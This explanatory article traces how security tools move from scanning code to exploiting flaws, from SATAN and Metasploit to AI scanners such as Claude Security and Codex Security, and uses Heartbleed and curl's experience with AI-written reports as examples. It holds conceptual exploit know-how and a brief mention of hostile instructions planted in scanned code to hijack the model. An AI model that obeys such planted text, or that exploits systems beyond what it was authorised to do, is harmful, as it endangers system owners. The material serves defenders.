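# Vulnerability Scanning and Active Exploitation in AI Security Tools

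## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the stages between them

Vulnerability scanning means searching a computer system for flaws that would let someone misuse it. Active exploitation means using such a flaw, for example to read private data or take control of the machine. Attackers do both, and so do security professionals working for a system's owners. For decades the two jobs mostly required different programs, and often different specialists. AI models can now do both, so a security tool built on one may only list suspected flaws, or it may go on to exploit them.

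CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. The cause may be a programming mistake, a careless setting, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect.

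A buffer overflow, a common kind of flaw, can occur when a program copies an input into memory without checking its length. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an overlong input that takes advantage of it is the exploit. The payload is the code that the input carries, which then runs with the program's privileges. Testers can pair one exploit with many payloads, because the exploit determines how an attacker gets in and the payload determines what happens next.

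A proof of concept demonstrates that a vulnerability is real. For the overflow, it could be anything from an input that only crashes the program to a complete exploit with a payload. Someone who hears only that a proof of concept exists therefore learns little about how close anyone is to an attack.

A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, often because the software's maintainers do not know about it. An n-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a fix that many users have not installed. Attackers exploit n-days during the "patch gap" between a fix's release and its installation. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the fix itself helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Usage of these terms varies, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* treats "zero day" as one of several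 terms that need a formal definition.

### Seven stages of testing

Going from a program's code to control of a machine running it involves seven stages, which differ in what reaches the target and what it does there.

| Stage | What the tester sends | What comes back | What changes on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading code or settings | Nothing to the running system | Lines of code or settings that look unsafe | Nothing |
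| 2. Inferring a flaw from a version number | An ordinary connection | The program's name and version, to look up in a list of known flaws | Nothing beyond a log entry |
| 3. Sending a harmless probe | A request that flawed and sound systems answer differently | An answer that fits one or the other | Log entries and some extra load |
| 4. Triggering the flaw | Input that sets off the faulty behaviour | A crash, an error or another visible symptom | The program may stop or lose data |
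| 5. Running a full exploit on an isolated copy | A complete exploit, often with a payload | Proof of the effect, such as the contents of a protected file | The tester may control the copy; the real system stays as it was |
| 6. Running it on a live system | The same exploit | The same effect, now with real data or real privileges | The system's security, and perhaps its availability |
| 7. Acting inside the compromised system | Commands and often further tools | Files, passwords, routes to other machines | Possibly files, accounts and settings, there and on neighbouring machines |

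Reading code or settings doesn't affect a running system, and it can reveal flaws that no outside request would. A version number is weaker evidence. Many programs announce their name and version when someone connects, and testers call collecting these announcements "banner grabbing", but an administrator can change the announcement. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, because some flaws need a special configuration. A machine without that configuration is safe from those flaws even if it runs the affected version.

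A probe meant to be harmless can still disrupt a system. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that any direct interaction with a system can halt it unexpectedly, and that some scans can make older systems fail. The more closely a scan resembles normal traffic, the less likely it is to cause problems.

Triggering some flaws does more harm than triggering others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws that a language model from the AI company Anthropic found. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, lets an attacker remotely crash any machine that responds over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. Triggering this flaw is itself an attack, because the attacker can crash the machine repeatedly to keep it offline. The other flaw,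 in the video library FFmpeg, also causes a crash, but the researchers thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

A tester can use exactly the same input to run an exploit on an isolated copy and on a live system. Because only the target machine differs, the tester's control over network connections is as important as the exploit itself. After a successful break-in, testers may raise their privileges, install more tools and use the first machine to reach others. Some agree beforehand to stop at a level of access that is enough to show that damage could follow.

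### Where exploitation begins

Read-only scanning neither triggers a flaw nor changes the target. It clearly includes reading code and checking version numbers, but harmless probes are less clear-cut. Requesting a normal page and examining the reply is read-only. Sending deliberately malformed traffic is harder to classify, because its safety depends on how the target handles it. In their NIST guide, Scarfone and colleagues draw the line differently, calling testing "passive" if it involves no direct interaction with the target and "active" if it does. By that definition, even requesting a version number is active testing, although it is not exploitation.

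Definitions of exploitation also differ. CERT/CC says an exploit's effect may be "as simple as demonstrating the existence of the vulnerability", which places the start of exploitation at stage four, triggering the flaw. Xiao and colleagues place it one stage later. In their experiments on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, a crash counted as a proof of concept but "not yet an exploit". An exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine's sandbox, the barrier around untrusted code, was supposed to protect. The broader definition suits someone worried about a server crashing, while the narrower one suits someone worried about an attacker taking control of it.

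The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses "active exploitation" more narrowly still. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines it as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. The term also covers failed attempts, including those against decoy machines, but not scanning, security research or proofs of concept. Laboratory demonstrations are not relevant because the agency's catalogue is for flaws that attackers are using in the real world.

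CISA's definition combines a technique with a lack of permission, but the two are better treated separately. Authorization is the owner's consent to a test, and scope is the list of systems and actions that the consent covers. A hired tester may be authorized to go as far as stage seven, while a stranger may not be authorized even to probe. The NIST guide describes covert testing, in which senior management approves a simulated attack without telling the organization's technical staff. Those staff cannot tell from the traffic alone that the attack is authorized.

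### Scans and penetration tests

Security professionals distinguished vulnerability scanning from exploitation well before AI tools arrived. According to the NIST guide SP 800-115, a vulnerability scanner checks only for the "possible existence" of a vulnerability, while the attack phase of a penetration test exploits the vulnerability to confirm that it exists.

A scanner identifies the operating system and main programs on each machine and matches them against a database of known flaws. This is fast and covers many machines, but Scarfone and colleagues list several weaknesses. Scanners raise many false alarms, so someone with expertise has to interpret the results. They also rate each flaw separately, so they can miss a serious danger created by several minor flaws together. Scanners also take little account of how a machine is used. For example, one may report a file server for sending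 passwords unencrypted even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords.

A penetration test imitates a real attacker. The guide divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, but notes that many other groupings are acceptable. During planning, the rules of engagement are set out in a document that authorises the test team to carry out defined activities. Discovery includes scanning, so a penetration test usually contains a vulnerability scan. If an attack succeeds, the testers return to discovery from their new position and look for the next step. This lets them find combinations of vulnerabilities that a scanner misses. Penetration testing is labour-intensive, and confirming flaws by attacking them carries more risk than any other kind of assessment in the guide. Even experienced testers cannot eliminate the chance of damaging a system. One precaution the guide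 suggests is testing duplicates of working systems, which corresponds to stage five.

The names do not match the stages exactly, and a product sold as a scanner may reach stage four. According to Scarfone and colleagues, many scanners include tests for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. Such a test can bring down the machine it is checking, and scanners often let the user turn off all tests of this kind.

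### From SATAN to Metasploit

That overlap goes back to the early public tools. In the early 1990s, COPS checked the machine it was installed on for common weaknesses, and Internet Security Scanner probed machines remotely. SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, made remote scanning much easier. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it for free in April 1995, with a point-and-click interface in a web browser. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written by a member of the US Energy Department's computer incident team, describes its three settings and calls all of them "attacks". The light setting listed the machines that responded and some of the services they offered. The normal setting connected to common services to work out the operating system and likely flaws. The heavy setting also looked for known weaknesses, such as public directories that anyone could alter.

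Farmer and Venema's *What SATAN Is* (1995) describes a tool that reports problems "without actually exploiting them". They conceded that it was a "two-edged sword" and said they had more intrusive tools that they did not intend to release publicly. The press remained alarmed, and The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

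Nessus, a free scanner that Renaud Deraison began in 1998, went further. In *Announce : Nessus Alpha 1* (1998), Deraison listed 46 plug-in modules containing attacks, some of them for denial of service, and told users to run the program only against their own networks. According to a description in the code repository of the operating system DragonFly BSD, Nessus "will really attempt to exploit the vulnerability" rather than rely on version numbers. By 2000 it performed more than 500 checks. In *Nessus* (2000), a USENIX magazine article for system administrators, Deraison and Jordan Hrycaj wrote that it could run "real attacks, often called exploits", but that these only tested for flaws and did not perform a "break-in". Their scanner triggered flaws and then stopped, which corresponds to stage four.

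HD Moore built Metasploit to handle exploitation, which Nessus left out. In 2003, Moore was working on a penetration testing team and found most public exploit code useless for professional work, because it hard-coded details that varied between systems and did not document the flaw's constraints. Moore (2010) recalled in *Metasploit and Money* that the first public version had 11 exploits and was poorly received. The second version followed in April 2004 with 18 exploits and 27 payloads, according to the announcement, *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (Moore, 2004). Users could combine exploits with payloads, so testers no longer had to write an exploit to use one. Moore said in Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012) that the purpose was to democratize security. By Moore's account, experienced exploit writers dismissed the second version as a toy for amateurs.

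Security tools soon linked scanning to exploitation. Release notes on Rapid7's blog (2007) describe a version of Metasploit that could import Nessus results, match them to its own exploits and launch automated attacks against a network. Rapid7, which sold a vulnerability scanner, bought Metasploit in 2009.

### What AI changes

Earlier automated tools could use only exploits that a person had already written. SATAN did not exploit the flaws it found because its developers left out the exploit code, and Metasploit could attack only flaws for which someone had contributed a module. A language model can write a new exploit for a flaw it has just found.

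Carlini and colleagues describe how this works with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. They place a program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems, and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model works as an agent, meaning it can operate tools by itself. It reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to check whether the flaw is real, and repeats these steps as needed. Its final output is either a statement that it found nothing or a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof-of-concept exploit. The model can therefore go from stage one to stage four, and sometimes to stage five, without handing over to another tool or specialist.

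The person giving the instructions doesn't need to be an expert either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a general trend of AI compressing an attacker's work into fewer steps and lowering the expertise required. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker who has an exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources.

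Users of older tools could learn how far a program might go by looking at the code it contained. This does not work for a model that can do the work of every stage, because where it stops depends on its instructions, the tools and network connections it has, and any safeguards its developer has added.

The point at which a tool stops matters because of the risk of accidents and misuse, and CERT/CC (1995) warned of both when SATAN appeared. SATAN's exploratory mode could move beyond the machines a user had named and probe other people's machines, whose owners might mistake the probes for an attack. A read-only scanner that makes this mistake mostly leaves entries in a log, but a tool that exploits flaws can crash the machines or expose their data. CERT/CC also expected intruders to use SATAN to find victims, and feared that modified versions might include code to compromise systems. A list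 of flaws already helps intruders, but they still have to work out how to exploit one, and a tool that supplies a working exploit removes much of that work.

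## How tools detect a flaw without exploiting it

A tool that doesn't exploit a flaw has to infer its presence from the program's code, version number, settings or replies to harmless requests, each of which can mislead in a different way.

### Tracing untrusted input through code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Static application security testing (SAST) tools use it to search source code for paths through which an outsider's data could reach a dangerous operation.

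The tool first works out which functions call which others and how values pass between them. It then marks every place where outside data enters, such as a search box on a web page, and every operation that hostile data could subvert, such as a database query. Next it follows each piece of outside data through the program. If the data passes through a function that the tool recognises as making it safe, the tool stops following it. If the data reaches a dangerous operation first, the tool reports the path, with the file and line of each step.

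False alarms are common because programmers often write their own safety checks, which the tool may not recognise. The tool can also lose track of data that leaves the program and comes back, for example through another service. Some flaws involve no suspicious path. For example, an online shop may show an order to any customer who enters the order number. The shop lacks a permission check, but the data takes the same path through the code as it would in a secure shop.

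### An AI model reading a repository

A language model can look for that missing check because it can infer what the program is supposed to do. It is given a repository, which holds a project's code and past changes, and often notes on how the owner runs the software. The model usually starts by writing a threat model, a short summary of where an attack could come from. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful one lists where data from outsiders enters, where trusted parts meet untrusted ones, and which parts handle sensitive data.

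The model then forms a hypothesis, such as that the order page never checks who is making the request. It reads other files to test this, because a shared component might check permissions before any request reaches the page, or outsiders might not be able to reach the page at all. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether an attacker can reach the flawed code as one of its steps. If the hypothesis holds, the model writes a finding that cites the relevant lines.

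The typical error is a plausible but wrong finding. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) write that scanners relying purely on AI agents often produce many false positives, while they put the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, near zero. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing belongs to stage four because it triggers the flaw, and the failure provides evidence that a model can't produce by only reading code.

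Two scans of the same code can also return different findings because the agent adapts its analysis each time, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. A clean report is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. A conventional static analyser applies the same rules on every run, which is one reason OpenAI's *FAQ* on its own scanner recommends using both kinds of tool.

### Claude Security, Codex Security and CodeMender

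Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer scanners that work this way, but the scanners differ in the access they need and how far they go before reporting a flaw.

Claude Security, in public beta for business customers, reads the repositories a customer connects, up to eight per project. It writes a threat model, runs a first scan that can take minutes to hours, and then examines changes as programmers add them. The model reviews its own findings before the customer sees them. Each finding includes the flaw's location, the evidence for it, how an attacker would reach it, and a severity that depends on the codebase. For example, a database flaw behind a login rates "high" if an attacker could read and change data, but "medium" if it exposes only a few non-sensitive fields. The scans run on a Claude Mythos model, from the same family as the exploit-writing model described earlier, but customers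 receive only the findings and cannot prompt the scanning model directly. Anthropic's terms restrict the service to code that the customer owns and has the right to scan.

Anthropic also offers a plugin that scans code on the user's own machine, using whichever models the user's account includes. It can scan any repository the user can clone. Some of its agents look for flaws, and others independently review each one. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* states that a scan changes the code directory only by adding a folder containing the report. However, the plugin runs with all the user's permissions and adds no isolation of its own, so it could alter the code even though it is designed not to. Anthropic advises users to isolate the session before scanning code they don't trust, which might contain instructions meant to hijack the model.

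OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a service of the same name that connects to GitHub repositories. The service copies the code temporarily into an isolated container and can produce findings without building the program. It also tries to reproduce likely flaws inside the container, and its report marks those it reproduces as validated. According to OpenAI, a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository. Between March and June 2026, the service examined more than 30 million changes across more than 30,000 codebases.

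CodeMender divides its work between a program on the user's machine and an AI agent on Google's servers. The local program sends the agent selected files, snippets and command results, but never the whole repository, and Google keeps this session data for up to seven days. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes separate commands for finding, verifying and fixing flaws. The "find" command scans the code for suspected flaws, whereas "verify" builds the program and tries to exploit them. Users can therefore tell from the command whether they are about to move from detection to exploitation.

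These products also use older methods. Popa and Flynn (2025) write in *Introducing CodeMender* that Google DeepMind gave the agent static analysis and fuzzing tools. In one case, a crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the agent traced the cause to a mistake elsewhere, in how the program tracked nested elements in a document.

### Versions, settings and replies

The remaining methods examine installed systems and usually don't need source code. Version matching, the second stage, starts from a banner or, if the scanner can log in, the machine's list of installed software. The scanner compares each version number with the ranges in a catalogue such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). CyberDefenders' *Backporting* describes an entry that covers versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, before 3.0.14. A scanner that finds version 3.0.13 reports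 the flaw. This method can detect only publicly known flaws.

The typical error in version checking comes from backporting, the practice of copying a fix into an older version of a program without moving to the newer one. Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system to businesses, does this routinely and warns that tools relying only on version numbers report false positives. Logging in to the machine helps, because the full package number usually includes the distributor's revision. But a scanner that logs in can still miss a flaw, because a program that has been running since before an update may still be using the old library in memory.

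A scanner can read a machine's configuration to find flaws that a version number doesn't reveal, such as a database that accepts connections without a password. It logs in, collects the machine's settings and lists where they differ from a written standard. Tenable's *Nessus Scan Tuning Guide* calls these checks "compliance scans". They usually go wrong by ignoring how people use the machine, as in the earlier example of the public file server.

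Probing, the third stage, needs only a network address. The scanner sends a request and judges from the reply whether the system is flawed. A sound product may answer as a flawed one would, causing a false alarm, and a lost reply can hide a real flaw. Finding a suitable request is often harder than interpreting the reply. InfosecMatter's *Oracle WebLogic Server RCE (CVE-2020-14882)* reproduces the description of a Nessus check for a flaw that let attackers run commands on Oracle's WebLogic server. Nessus could not determine whether servers running two older release lines were affected, because nobody had published a reliable exploit for those releases. In such cases, a scanner can detect a flaw only after someone has learned how to exploit it.

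### Safety settings in Nessus, Nmap and Metasploit

Makers of network scanners have long had to decide what to do when the only reliable test for a flaw is dangerous. *Understanding the Nessus Safe Checks Option* explains Tenable's policy for its Nessus scanner. Tenable's developers try to write every check so that it leaves nothing behind except perhaps a log entry. If the only workable check might crash the service being tested, they write it anyway and mark it unsafe.

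A setting called "safe checks" disables these plug-ins, and Tenable's *Advanced Scan Settings* lists it as on by default. Denial-of-service tests run only when the user turns safe checks off. Some older plug-ins switch methods instead of being disabled. One for the Apache web server checks only the server's banner when safe checks are on, and sends a query when they are off. Its findings can therefore rest on weaker or stronger evidence, depending on a setting the report's reader may not know about. Tenable recommends keeping safe checks on for working networks and turning them off to examine test equipment more fully.

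Nmap, a free network-mapping program, sorts its add-on scripts into categories defined in its *Usage and Examples*. "Safe" scripts are not designed to crash services, consume large amounts of resources or exploit security holes. "Intrusive" scripts carry too high a risk of crashing the target, using up its resources or looking malicious to its administrators to count as safe. "Exploit" scripts actively exploit a flaw, and "vuln" scripts check for specific known flaws. Because "vuln" describes a script's purpose and "safe" its expected side effects, a script can be both. Even the default set includes a few mildly intrusive scripts, and Nmap's documentation warns against running it on a network without permission.

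Metasploit is mainly an exploitation tool, but many of its modules include a "check" function that estimates whether a target is vulnerable before the exploit runs. Metasploit's developers define six possible results for this check, based on the evidence behind each. A module's author can also add an automatic check, whose result determines whether the exploit goes ahead.

| Result | What the check established | Does the exploit go ahead? |
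|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | Nothing, because the module has no check | No |
| Unknown | Too little, for example because the target timed out | No |
| Safe | The check could not trigger the flaw, or found no such service | No |
| Detected | The service is running, but may or may not be flawed | Yes |
| Appears | Indirect evidence, such as a version number, points to the flaw | Yes |
| Vulnerable | The check used the flaw and obtained proof, such as a file's contents | Yes |

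The operator can override a negative result. "Safe" here describes the target, while in Nmap it describes the test, so a "safe" result may come from a check that tried to trigger the flaw and failed. The top result requires the check to exploit the flaw and return hard evidence. On a live system that is already stage six, even though the user only asked for a check.

### Heartbleed tested three ways

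Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014, shows how these kinds of evidence compare. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, along with the message's length. The second computer then sent the message back. Vulnerable versions used the stated length without checking it, as Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). If the sender overstated the length, the server filled the gap with data from its own memory, returning up to about 64 kilobytes. That data could include passwords and the server's private encryption keys.

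The Heartbleed flaw affected OpenSSL 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f. According to Rapid7's *Using Nexpose to Stop the Bleeding* (2014), the commercial scanner Nexpose included a check that looked for a vulnerable version number in a web server's replies. But a server with a vulnerable version number could still be safe. Debian, a popular Linux distribution, backported the patch on the day the flaw became public. A blogger working on a Debian machine, marcoguerri (2014), found that its OpenSSL still reported its version as 1.0.1e although it was no longer vulnerable. Servers whose owners had built OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature were also safe.

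Estimates based on product names had a similar weakness. Codenomicon, a security firm that found the flaw independently of Google, suggested that 66% of secure websites were vulnerable, a figure that matched the combined market share of two web servers. Durumeric and colleagues thought this might well be too high. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of secure sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

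At first, the only obvious way to test a server directly was to try to retrieve its memory. Within days, David Chan, a security engineer at the browser maker Mozilla, published an alternative in *Testing for Heartbleed vulnerability without exploiting the server* (2014). The patched OpenSSL checked the stated length and also ignored certain other malformed messages that vulnerable versions answered. Chan's test sent one of these other messages. A reply, which contained no private memory, indicated that the server lacked the patch. Chan expected a slightly higher chance of false positives because another library might respond the same way.

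Durumeric and colleagues used a similar probe to scan the whole internet. By their account, it never flagged a safe server as vulnerable, but it missed some vulnerable ones because their software recorded a server as safe, instead of unknown, when the test timed out. The choice of a harmless request did not cause these errors. To estimate how many servers were mislabelled, they used a later scan that also tried to fetch each server's home page after the test. The fetch failed for 24% of servers, and 44% of those had appeared safe, so at most 10.5% of all the servers could have been mislabelled. A comparison with an earlier scan gave a lower estimate of 6.5%.

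Another Nexpose check tried to trigger the flaw and examined the reply. If the reply contains memory that the server should have kept private, the server is vulnerable, whatever its version number. But the tester then holds that data, which might include a stranger's password. Chan also warned that such a test could crash the service. Many testers used this method anyway. Diquet (2014), in *Tool Release*, adopted Chan's technique for the SSLyze scanner and noted that most of the Heartbleed tests released by then exploited the flaw directly.

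For many flaws, a tester can show the fault without gaining anything useful to an attacker. Triggering Heartbleed, however, discloses memory, so the most direct test is accurate because it performs a small part of the exploit. Requesting less memory reduces the harm, but the server still returns data it should not disclose. Chan could avoid this only because the patch also happened to change a harmless behaviour that outsiders could observe.

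### When scanning does harm

Testing for Heartbleed also damaged machines that didn't have the flaw. Many HP servers contained an iLO 2, a small built-in computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. HP (2014) announced that the iLO 2 was not vulnerable to Heartbleed but could fail when a scanner tested it for the flaw. Restarting it required unplugging the entire server, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors security problems. This would also shut down any virtual machines running on the server. In *OA Heartbleed update?* (2014), a thread on HP's support forum, an administrator reported that the security team's scan had crashed about 500 iLO 2s in one night.

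The scanners had triggered a second flaw while looking for Heartbleed. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a separate entry, *CVE-2014-2601 Detail*, because an attacker could send the same traffic deliberately. Durumeric and colleagues received no reports of their own scans crashing these devices, and thought this was probably because their probe did not exploit Heartbleed. The absence of complaints is limited evidence, but it suggests that the choice of test mattered.

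Even ordinary requests can disrupt fragile equipment. Tenable has found that any kind of testing may crash routers and printers if a scanner pushes them too hard. One network storage device stopped serving web pages after repeated requests for addresses outside its administration page. Industrial controllers are also specialised and often old, and a crash can interrupt a physical process. Tenable says that safe checks cannot guarantee that a badly built system will survive even a ping, one of the simplest network messages. For sensitive networks, it suggests logging in to inspect machines or listening to existing traffic without sending anything.

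Other requests succeed and change something on the target. Some badly designed applications delete a record when anyone opens a particular link, so a scanner that follows every link will delete that record. Guessing passwords can lock real users out of their accounts. Nmap classifies its test for open proxies (servers that relay traffic for anyone) as intrusive because the script tries to send traffic through the target.

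Tools that only read code or systems still carry risks. Programmers sometimes leave passwords in source code, so a cloud service that scans the code may receive them too. A network scanner that logs in to hundreds of machines needs credentials for all of them, which makes it a valuable target. The report is also sensitive, since a finding from Claude Security explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Anthropic's plugin sets up its report folder so that Git, the software programmers use to track and share changes, ignores it by default. Otherwise a programmer could accidentally publish details of unfixed flaws along with the code.

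## How a finding is proved, and where proof becomes an exploit

Someone has to check every flaw a scanner reports, and checking can take more work than the scan. Most code in a working program is sound, so even an accurate scanner can produce more false alarms than real findings.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a certain kind of flaw could occur, and 50 of them are flawed. A scanner flags 90% of the flawed places and 10% of the sound ones. It finds 45 flaws and misses five, but it also flags 95 sound places. Of its 140 reports, 45, or 32%, are real.

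The scanner's recall, the share of real flaws that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is only 32%. Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are. In a program with only 10 flawed places, the same scanner would report 9 real flaws and 99 false ones, a precision of about 8%. "False positive rate" could mean either the 10% of sound places that the scanner flagged or the 68% of its reports that were wrong.

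According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, an early version of Codex Security found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories. OpenAI did not say how many false alarms it also raised. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* announced that false positive rates had fallen by more than half during testing, but it gave no starting rate, so the drop could have been from 80% to 35% or from 4% to 1%.

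Anthropic has published figures on how many of the vulnerabilities reported by Claude Mythos Preview are real. Through Project Glasswing, the company gives selected organisations access to the model to find flaws in important software, and it also uses the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to deserve a high or critical rating.

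That is much better than the scanner in the example, but Anthropic didn't explain how it chose the 1,752, so the unchecked findings may be less accurate. The figure also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it, which he called "a big problem". Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

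### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program installed on billions of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that by early July only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", generated text that described flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours, so finding one genuine vulnerability took between 30 and 240 person-hours.

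The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed share had recovered to 15 or 16%, and almost every report showed signs of AI help. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Stenberg as saying in May that more than one report arrived per day, double the 2025 rate.

Curl has also received two sets of findings directly from Anthropic's tools. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not labelled vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them (*Mythos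 finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026).

The second set came in November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

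The accuracy of these tools therefore depends on what counts as correct. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real mistake in the code, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because the curl project had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Curl is also one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so few serious flaws are left to find. The findings came with reproducers, which are inputs or scripts that make the problem happen again. These showed that curl misbehaved, but not whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

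### Five kinds of proof

Stronger evidence answers more of these questions, but it is also more useful to an attacker who obtains it.

| Kind of proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written argument | Where the flaw might be and how it would work | Whether the flaw exists | A place to look and a theory to test |
| An input that crashes the program | The code has a fault, and this input reaches it | Whether the fault can do more than stop the program | A possible way to knock the program out, and a starting point for an exploit |
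| A harmless marker retrieved from a test system | The attack got past a security barrier | Whether real systems have the same weakness | A method of reading protected data on similar systems |
| Controlled code execution on an isolated copy | An attacker can run commands of their choice on that copy | Whether the attack works against the real system's version, settings and defences | Most of a working attack, which may need adapting to each target |
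| Exploitation of the live system | That system was vulnerable at that moment | How much further an attacker could go | An attack known to work on a real target, and any data or access the tester failed to remove |

A written argument can be correct at every step and still not establish whether a flaw exists. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks an address against a list of approved destinations, decodes it, and then sends the user there. A static analyser can trace the address through the program and confirm that it was checked, but it usually can't determine whether the check still holds after the decoding. The flaw exists only if it doesn't. Arguments can also be convincing and wrong. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes one of Stenberg's favourite examples of slop, a May 2025 report that claimed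 a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol.

A crash shows that a flaw is real, but its importance varies. Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that a crash may let an attacker take a service offline, lead to code execution, or be a reliability problem that nobody can exploit. He argues that only further testing can distinguish these cases.

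To use a marker, the tester puts a long random string in a place that an attacker should not be able to read, such as a protected file on a test copy. A tool that returns the string must have reached it, because guessing it is practically impossible. A computer can check the result by comparing two strings, and no real data leaves the system. The tester must make sure the string appears nowhere else, for example in a public log. The secret in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox experiments was a marker of this kind. By their definition, this kind of proof is an exploit, because it is itself a working way past the barrier.

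Running an exploit on an isolated copy of software can prove that an attack is possible without showing how likely it is to succeed elsewhere. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The report included a Docker image, a packaged copy of the software and its environment, in which others could reproduce the attack. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. But the team rated the flaw high rather than critical, because the attack worked only if the upload size, the computer's memory layout and several other conditions were all right. Stenberg expected most real attempts to cause only a crash.

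Exploiting the live system removes doubt about its settings and defences, but it carries all the risks of stage six. Testing a copy with the same versions and settings can often show whether the finding is real.

### DARPA's proof of vulnerability

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems competed to find and fix software flaws without human help. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes as an input that triggers abnormal behaviour, such as a crash. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to examine open-source programs containing 63 known flaws, most of them planted.

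According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the input had to trigger the flaw through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. Sanitizers, checks built into a test copy of the program, stop it when it breaks a rule, for example by writing outside its allotted memory. A computer could therefore judge each submission by running it. This method also limited what counted as a flaw. The organisers sent out static analysis reports for the systems to assess, and according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, a report was correct only if it described a crash that a harness could reach and a sanitizer could detect.

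The proof belongs to stage four because no system had to read protected data or take control of a machine. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, focused on exploitation. The newer competition gave one or two points for a proof and three to six for a working patch. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers based the points on how much work each result would save a developer, and a proof shows only that the bug exists.

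The semi-final had required each system to produce its own proof for any flaw it patched. This disadvantaged systems that were better at fixing flaws than at triggering them, so in the final the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. Three teams built systems that could patch suspected flaws without triggering them first. They limited the number of these patches and submitted them late, because a wrong submission lowered a team's score. Theori, one of the three, had the second-highest total before these accuracy penalties and finished third.

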